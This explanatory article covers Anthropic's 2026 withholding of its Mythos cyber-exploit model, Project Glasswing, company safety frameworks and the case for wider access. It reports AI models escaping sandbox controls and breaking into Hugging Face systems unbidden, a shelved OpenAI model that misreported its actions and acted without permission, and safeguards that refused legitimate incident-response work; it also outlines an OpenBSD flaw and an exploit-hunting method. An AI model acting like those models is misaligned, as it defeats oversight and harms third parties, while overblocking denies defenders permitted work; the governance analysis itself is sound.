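# When one AI company withholds a capability: who should decide, who should check, and how rivals respond

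## What it means to withhold an AI capability, and the case that raised the question

A company withholds an AI capability when it decides not to offer the public all or part of something its model can already do. The practice became widely debated on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a model that could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to use the model first, for defence, rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could repair their software before others built something similar. No public authority had ordered or reviewed this choice. Many people who accept that the danger was real still disagree about whether a company should make such a decision alone, and about what the decision achieves when rivals are close to matching the model.

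### Models, weights and software flaws

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text and computer code. Training sets the values of the numbers inside the program, which are called parameters or weights. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

A developer's control over a trained model depends on who holds the weights. Some developers publish them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, remove its restrictions and keep it permanently, because the developer cannot recall it. Anthropic keeps its weights private, and customers send requests over the internet, so the company can check who is asking, refuse a request or close an account. Every kind of partial release relies on that control, which the developer would lose if someone stole a copy of the weights.

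Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful work. A developer can train the model to decline certain requests, and can also run a classifier, a separate AI system that monitors traffic and intervenes when it detects a forbidden subject. Users who try to get around these measures are attempting a jailbreak. A system card is the developer's report on the tests it ran on a model, the risks it found and its decision about release.

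The other terms come from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use against a program's users, and an exploit is working code that does so. Finding flaws and building exploits are different skills, and the Mythos case is largely about building exploits. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no patch (a repair) exists. An N-day is a vulnerability that the makers have disclosed and patched, but it remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, consider N-days more dangerous in some ways, because the patch shows an attacker where to look. Knowledge of a flaw is equally useful for fixing it and for exploiting it, so it is hard to release a model's security skill to defenders without also releasing it to attackers.

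### The forms of withholding

A developer that withholds a capability must still decide who, if anyone, may use it. It can shelve the model entirely or let only its own staff use it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which it has done, but the difference is large, because a company that uses a model internally can still write software, do research and build the next model with it. The commentator thezvi noted in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself.

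Gated access limits the model to users the developer has chosen or vetted. Staged release adds users in stages, with a review between each, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A developer can also sell a public version with the most dangerous functions blocked. A variant of this gives customers the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that since August 2026, customers of certain security products receive a suggested patch or an alert from the restricted model but cannot type instructions to it. Anthropic reasons that most of the risk arises when a user can steer the model directly.

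Delayed training comes earlier in a model's life. The developer postpones building the capability, so strictly there is nothing yet to withhold, and the practice belongs with pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. During such a delay, the company itself also lacks the new capability. Among the other forms, this is true only of complete shelving.

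A company can combine these forms or move from one to another. In fifteen weeks, Mythos went from internal use to gated access, and then to a blocked public version alongside a gated one.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple search method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They placed a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. To spread the search, they had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, then assigned separate copies to different files, starting with the highest rated. Another copy read the resulting reports and discarded the trivial ones.

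One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that another computer has confirmed receiving. When a new confirmation arrives, the code checks that the end of the confirmed range is plausible, but not the start. If an attacker sets the start about two billion positions away, the subtraction that OpenBSD uses to compare positions overflows and gives a result with the wrong sign. The system then treats the start as both before the gap and beyond the newest data. It deletes the only entry in its list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it remotely. A thousand runs of the search on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

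Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already find flaws but was poor at exploiting them. Given vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it partially succeeded by gaining control of the processor's registers. The 181 figure counts successful attempts rather than separate flaws, and Mozilla had already patched all the flaws in the next version of Firefox. The exploits also worked only in a stand-alone shell for the JavaScript engine, which lacks a complete browser's other defences. The test therefore measured skill at writing exploits and did not produce 181 usable attacks on people's computers.

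The researchers also ran their models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets.

An anecdote in the same report may matter more to a decision about release than either benchmark. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit. A tool like that increases the number of people who can carry out attacks, as well as speeding up those who already could. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skills to general gains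 in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which other developers were also pursuing.

Most of this evidence came from a company describing its own product, and outsiders could check little of it in April. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the researchers could not safely publish them. They published cryptographic hashes for some. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that lets readers confirm later that the company had the document at the time. Security contractors they hired reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported a step up over earlier frontier models in a field where performance was already improving fast. This finding is milder than Anthropic's talk of a watershed, but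 it supports the main claim.

### The decision of 7 April and Project Glasswing

Early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of the kind, before staff could use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February. The public learned of the model in March through a data leak that Fortune reported (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

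Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that it withheld the model because the skills that made it valuable for defence could also speed up attacks if broadly available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were more specific in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, writing that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

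Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was discretionary, even under its own rules. According to a footnote in the system card, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary rulebook for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic's overall finding under the policy was that catastrophic risks remained low.

Anthropic instead gave a limited group of organisations access. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three makers of chips and devices (Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA), three network and security firms (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms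 limited them to cybersecurity work, such as scanning their own code and the open-source software they depend on. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

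Several partners had more than one relationship with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined as defenders and also offered participants the model through their cloud services. Google also builds its own frontier models. These firms maintain a great deal of the world's software, so their other ties don't show that Anthropic chose badly. But access had commercial value as well as safety benefits, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power in the security business. Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be a better home for the work.

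On 2 June the company admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, bringing the programme to about 200 members. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the new members' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major one could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Anthropic estimated in its announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

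### What the law required

No United States law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, barred the company from selling it, or specified who must get access when a developer restricts a model. The laws that did apply to frontier developers, such as California's SB 53, required them to assess and disclose risks, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and discussed the model's offensive and defensive skills with US officials. The government also had powers it could have used to restrict access, as an export-control order in June would show. It did not use them in April, and the decision stayed with the company.

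The legal position had changed little by the autumn. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* on 30 September that the United States would keep a self-regulatory framework for the major developers. Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out proposals for legislation in November, including a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept pace with their capability.

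### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the members of Project Glasswing. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 can pass dangerous requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply refuse them. The switch happens when classifiers detect one of three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The user is notified of the switch. Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions include one. *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 also gives degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

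In early tests, outsiders seeking rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests. But the British institute made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic conceded that probably nobody can rule such methods out. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

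The timing is harder to interpret. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it judged its safeguards ready. The two statements may be consistent if the earlier one meant safeguards that were both strong and precise, because Fable 5 gave up precision. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would catch harmless work, and for the time being most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Nolan that confidence in the safeguards explained the timing. Nolan also observes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Outsiders could not tell how much each consideration influenced the decision, and no outside body was responsible for finding out.

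The gate around the restricted model has since become more formal. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers since 6 October:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems in order to test them, including building exploits |
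| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier. Applicants Anthropic rejects may reapply after seven days. The company can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

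### Main events to December 2026

- 24 February: Anthropic's staff begin to use an early version of Mythos Preview.
- March: A data leak reveals that the model exists.
- 7 April: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release and launches Project Glasswing.
- 2 June: About 150 more organisations join.
- 9 June: Fable 5 goes on general release, and Glasswing members get Mythos 5.
- Later in June: A US export-control directive makes Anthropic suspend both models; access later returns.
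- 21 August: Security products begin to pass on Mythos 5's results without access to the model.
- September: Amodei calls on the industry to slow down.
- 29 September: Six US companies sign a voluntary White House accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic opens its three tiers of vetted access.
- 30 November: Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model.
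- December: The public can use Fable 5.2; Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers the same underlying model to vetted organisations.

### Four views of who should decide

Some people would leave the decision with the developer, which knows its model best and can act at once. Others want capabilities widely available, arguing that defenders outside the group given access need them too. A third group wants a public veto, which would give a public authority the legal power to block or reverse a release. A fourth would have companies act together under outside inspection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, leans this way, arguing that the industry should slow its progress so that safety work can catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks in reply whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed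 to slow. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about principle, including whether a private company can have the right to make such a decision and to whom it must answer. If competitors fill the gap within weeks, one developer's restraint achieves little, and a veto that binds a single country may achieve little more. If a delay hinders hospitals and small software projects more than it hinders attackers, the case for wide access is stronger. How far anyone should trust a public authority with a veto depends partly on how the United States government has used the power it already had.

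## The case for letting the developer decide

The case for leaving the decision with the developer rests partly on a right, since a business may normally decline to sell what it makes, and partly on competence. Anthropic built Mythos Preview and knew it better than anyone else did, could act within days, and stood to pay for harm it caused. No public authority had the job of deciding instead. The right to decide is separate from the ability to decide well, so someone could think that Anthropic had the right to withhold the model but used it badly, or that it chose well but should never have had the choice.

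### The right not to sell

The US Supreme Court held in 1919, in *United States v. Colgate*, that a private business may generally choose whom it deals with. But a monopolist that refuses to deal in order to shut out competitors can break antitrust law, a common carrier such as a railway must serve all comers, and civil rights law forbids many businesses to turn customers away because of their race or religion. A software developer with several close rivals does not easily fit any of these exceptions.

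A developer's right over its own model justifies withholding the model much better than it justifies releasing it. If a company keeps a model entirely to itself, other people still have what they had before. Releasing it can expose strangers to attacks, and owning the model does not settle whether the company may put them at that risk. Gated access falls in between, because the organisations that Anthropic admitted gained something their competitors lacked. So for anything other than complete shelving, a defender of the developer's discretion also needs the arguments from competence.

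### Knowledge, speed and liability

A developer has the weights, training records and test results before anyone outside sees the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on choices made at this stage: how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside it, and whether it is willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. On this view, the people who make those choices are best placed to judge the result.

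Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much a developer can miss. OpenAI reports in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that, during internal security tests, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. An outside authority with less access might have missed the danger too. But a company can share what it knows with an inspector, so its superior knowledge is a reason to involve it in the decision but only a weak reason to let it decide alone.

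A developer can act faster than a legislature. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview in 24 hours before giving its staff access, and no parliament could pass a statute about a single model in that time. The developer's advantage is smaller over an agency that already has powers and staff. The US government's export-control order in June, for example, needed no new law.

Tort law, which lets people recover money from those whose carelessness injures them, is supposed to act as a check on the developer's judgment. In a passage of the essay quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI statute should not excuse them. He also says liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz, usually a critic, agrees with him on both points.

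The threat of a lawsuit is not enough, and one reason is the size of the possible damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what Ortutay reports was the largest offering on record. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no added reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

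Developers also face more liability for releasing a model than for withholding it. A hospital might sue the developer if attackers used a released model to break into its systems, but it would have no obvious claim if it suffered because the developer would not sell it the model. Tort law therefore pushes developers towards withholding, which will reassure people who fear a catastrophe and worry those who think losing the model's defensive uses matters more.

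The remaining argument is that somebody had to decide. Putting Mythos Preview on sale in April would also have been a decision, and no public body was ready to make it. This is probably the argument that persuades most easily, but it holds only until a public body is ready. The companies themselves treat the situation as temporary. OpenAI urges governments to act quickly to establish democratic control of frontier AI, and Amodei wants legislation. Someone who accepts that Anthropic was the right body to decide in April 2026 can still want a different one by April 2027.

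### The Race to the Top

Amodei's larger defence of his company concerns its effect on everyone else, through what he calls the Race to the Top. By this he means using competition to spread good practice, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The process starts when a company adopts a safety practice that outsiders can see. Some job candidates then choose the company because of it. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the employers they turned down why, and he reports that after a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert the same pressure. Rivals can also copy published safety methods, and published risk analyses help the public monitor the industry. If all this works, a careful company makes its competitors' models safer as well as its own.

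There is some documentary evidence of copying. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its central documents, the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, parallel Anthropic's policy. In another note, it credits Meta with influencing how it decides which dangers to track. But good practice can also come from outside the market leader. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI traces the idea of a responsible scaling policy to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

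Copying reports and procedures also costs a company less than giving up sales. Withholding is a harder case for the theory, because the customers whose preferences are supposed to drive the race cannot buy the model. A bank may admire Anthropic's caution and still buy a comparable tool from whoever will sell it one. The pressure for this kind of restraint has to come mainly from recruits, existing staff and public opinion.

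Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, staying in the lead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly for six years, and he points to revenue and commercial advantage it has given up. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is far from adequate. If he is right, the strategy draws rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence in exchange for safeguards that would be inadequate even if everyone adopted them.

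This is harder to answer because, as Amodei notes in a footnote to his essay, the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, though less powerfully. The case for leading then depends on how much extra influence the lead gives a company and how much it accelerates everyone, and Amodei doesn't estimate either. Mowshowitz has a smaller worry that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever practice they think it likes to hear about, and so mislead other employers about what recruits care about.

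### Who can stop a release

Both companies have written rules meant to constrain these choices. OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High level, and already during development if the model reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many hardened systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

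Before a release, OpenAI tests the model and compiles reports on its capabilities and safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads them and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections. Its advice is not binding, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair and can act without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster", in the framework's wording. The board of directors may reverse the decision.

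Changes to the rules go through nearly the same process. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. The chief executive, whom the framework most needs to restrain, can therefore rewrite it, subject to the board.

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and the law makes its commitments firmer. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, though OpenAI judges what is acceptable. A board committee oversees material changes to the framework, and the company publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days. The document refers readers to the older framework for details of who approves a deployment, and that framework gives the role to the chief executive.

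Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, likewise requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. In the versions that applied through 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 and gave it the power to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority.

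The Trust has indirect influence over a release because its trustees choose directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This means they can legally turn down profitable releases, though they have no duty to turn down any particular one.

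### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had been days or weeks from launching it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at doing difficult tasks without human help.

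The model OpenAI shelved did worse than its immediate predecessor in two areas of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe internally as well as in its products, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

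In April, Anthropic had worried about what users would do with Mythos Preview, and it could reduce that danger by choosing the users. Vetting customers helps much less when a model misreports its actions, because it misleads even honest customers, so shelving the model is a more natural response here than gated access. The episode also supports the argument from developers' knowledge, because OpenAI's researchers found the faults in internal tests before any customer could.

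It is weaker evidence that a company will give up something valuable for safety. An assistant that hides what it did and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so commercial judgment could have led to much the same decision. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, which it expected to be even more capable. Four weeks later it published a system card for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The card included tests of whether the model deceives users and respects warnings.

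On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also argued that the decision should be made earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that AI models are hard to document this rigorously because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

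### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic acted at an even earlier stage, pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay was mainly meant to improve the security around its weights and the quality of its alignment work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

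The stop was partial. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei expected to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. Existing models stayed on sale. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after transferring dozens in earlier months. Moving staff is arguably more telling than the stop itself, since a company that meant only to wait would have no reason to break up its strongest teams.

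Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both steps but says the six-week delay was to the release of a finished model, when it applied to a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain.

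The last measure covers how a company uses a new model before releasing it, which a rule about release alone would not restrict. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance.

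Anthropic gave something up by taking these measures, and it did so less than two weeks after its stock market debut. That counts in favour of trusting its present leaders. It is less clear how its new public shareholders will respond to a longer delay, or to one that a rival exploits.

### Whether a company can bind itself

One objection is that a company that writes its own rules can rewrite them when they begin to hurt the company. Early versions of Anthropic's policy, for example, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did.

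OpenAI's written policy includes a similar exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These sensible conditions rule out secret or unlimited reductions, but OpenAI could still loosen its rules because a competitor was careless, which is roughly the opposite of the Race to the Top.

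A sharper test came in August 2026. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and set out stronger safeguards for release.

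OpenAI may have done this in good faith. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Constantin estimates that the new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% of computing power, which is a lot to use just for appearances. But OpenAI was deciding what counted as safe enough while it had a valuable model waiting to pass. Rules also need people to apply them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

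A company that has recruited staff and won customers on its reputation for caution risks that reputation when it breaks a public promise, and the duty to publish changes makes it difficult to weaken the rules quietly. This gives the rules some force, though only while recruits and customers care about caution and have somewhere better to go. Defenders of company rules can also answer that legislatures repeal laws too, but this argument is weaker, because repeal requires the agreement of many people who do not profit from the product.

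The written rules also played a limited role in these cases. Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, and by Amodei's account the November delay followed a recent decision to demand a higher standard than before. Executives went beyond what they had promised, which reflects well on their judgment but offers little protection if a successor judges differently. Even the current leadership has adopted less than it thinks the industry needs. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days before a new frontier model contributes to capabilities research, while Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a wait of 14 days.

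## The case for wide access instead

Some critics would object to Anthropic's decision even if a company could bind itself perfectly to its commitments. They think restricting a dangerous capability is the wrong remedy, whoever does it, because the capability will spread anyway and most defenders go without it in the meantime. They would focus on resilience, which means building systems that are hard to break into and quick to repair, and on giving good tools to as many defenders as possible.

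### The resilience argument

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, makes a detailed case for wide access. It first argues that restricting a single model only delays the spread of its capabilities by months. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, that they trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If so, somebody will publish an open model with the skills of Mythos within about a year, and foreign companies outside American oversight may soon have closed ones too. Anthropic made a similar prediction in May, when it wrote that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

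The Center also worries about how governments and companies use those months. Mythos finds flaws faster than people can repair them, so the Center wants money for faster patching and for tools that detect break-ins from unusual behaviour, even when nobody knows which flaw the attacker used. It fears that export controls and release reviews will absorb the money and attention instead. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and its June executive order on AI was vague about improving security practices.

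This is the weakest part of the argument, because the Center does not show that one kind of spending displaced the other. An administration that wanted a smaller CISA could have proposed the same cut even if Mythos had never existed, and Project Glasswing put money into finding and fixing flaws. Restrictions more plausibly compete with patching for political attention, since the press covers dangerous new models far more often than maintenance budgets.

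The Center also worries that once people accept that a company may choose who uses a powerful model, less well-meaning companies could give the same reason for controlling who gets AI and what it tells them. Events since April lend this some support. Anthropic has admitted many more users, but eight months later it still restricts access through formal tiers, and it has restricted each new Mythos model.

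### Expertise that fifty firms lack

Ten days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that language models work best on material that resembles their training data, which for software means popular open-source projects, browsers and the Linux kernel. The makers of that software were well represented among the first fifty or so organisations. Mythos was probably weaker on industrial control systems, the software inside medical devices, regional banking systems and old embedded equipment.

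That weakness protects less than it seems to, because a person can supply the knowledge the model lacks. An engineer who knows how a particular medical pump communicates with its controller could tell the model where to look, and so could an attacker with the same background. Anthropic's staff and the large software vendors mostly lack this knowledge. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to give access to academic researchers and specialists in these fields, who could look for the flaws before attackers do.

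They said explicitly that this did not have to mean making Mythos widely available. They asked for structured access, independent audits and more data, including the false-alarm rate. Their argument therefore supports a larger and more varied group of users, but it does not show that Anthropic should have released the model without restricting access. One reader commented beneath the essay that it ignored the extra risk of abuse once professors began sharing the model with their students.

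Anthropic has since met some of these demands. In its May update, it reported that it and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved one of those two ratings. The June expansion added sectors, including healthcare, that ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* describes as notably absent from the original group. But Anthropic did not name the new members or their countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include, for example, medical device makers.

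### Defenders left outside

Even after that expansion, Glasswing did not include most of the world's governments, universities and small firms. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that tight controls on releases also make it harder for start-ups, ordinary companies and independent researchers to invent new defences. A list of trusted institutions will tend to favour established ones.

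Scorah and Petras (2026), who run an alliance for AI accountability, object in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that Anthropic invited no union, civil society group or accountability organisation, while several of the companies it did invite profit from AI. They call the decision to warn others laudable. However, unions have no operating systems to scan with the model, so such groups lacked a say in the decision, and selling the model more widely would not have given them one.

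The best evidence that restrictions hurt defenders comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked during internal tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its security team needed to analyse a large volume of real attack commands and malicious code. The team first sent this material to commercial models, which Fortune (2026) later reported were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

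Hugging Face ran into the safeguards on public models here, which is a different problem from being refused Mythos. By May, Anthropic had begun to lift some of those safeguards for security professionals it had vetted, so an account approved in advance might have solved the problem. But a company under attack has no time to apply, and Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model of their own ready. The episode is a strong argument for keeping good open models legal, but a weaker one for releasing the most powerful model, because the open model Hugging Face already had access to was enough.

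### Verified access and open weights

Wide access can mean quite different policies. OpenAI takes a middle position in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began. It opposes deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and would admit thousands of defenders through identity checks and published criteria. But it limited its most permissive security model to vetted users. In September it planned to release its Astra model broadly and give trusted testers the strongest cyber capabilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic began by choosing its partners and has since opened its tiers to applications, so the two companies differ less than they did in April.

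Supporters of open weights go much further, since open models involve no vetting. Although the Linux Foundation has gated access as a launch partner in Glasswing, its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need equally capable models. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that open tools spread this capability beyond a few rich organisations.

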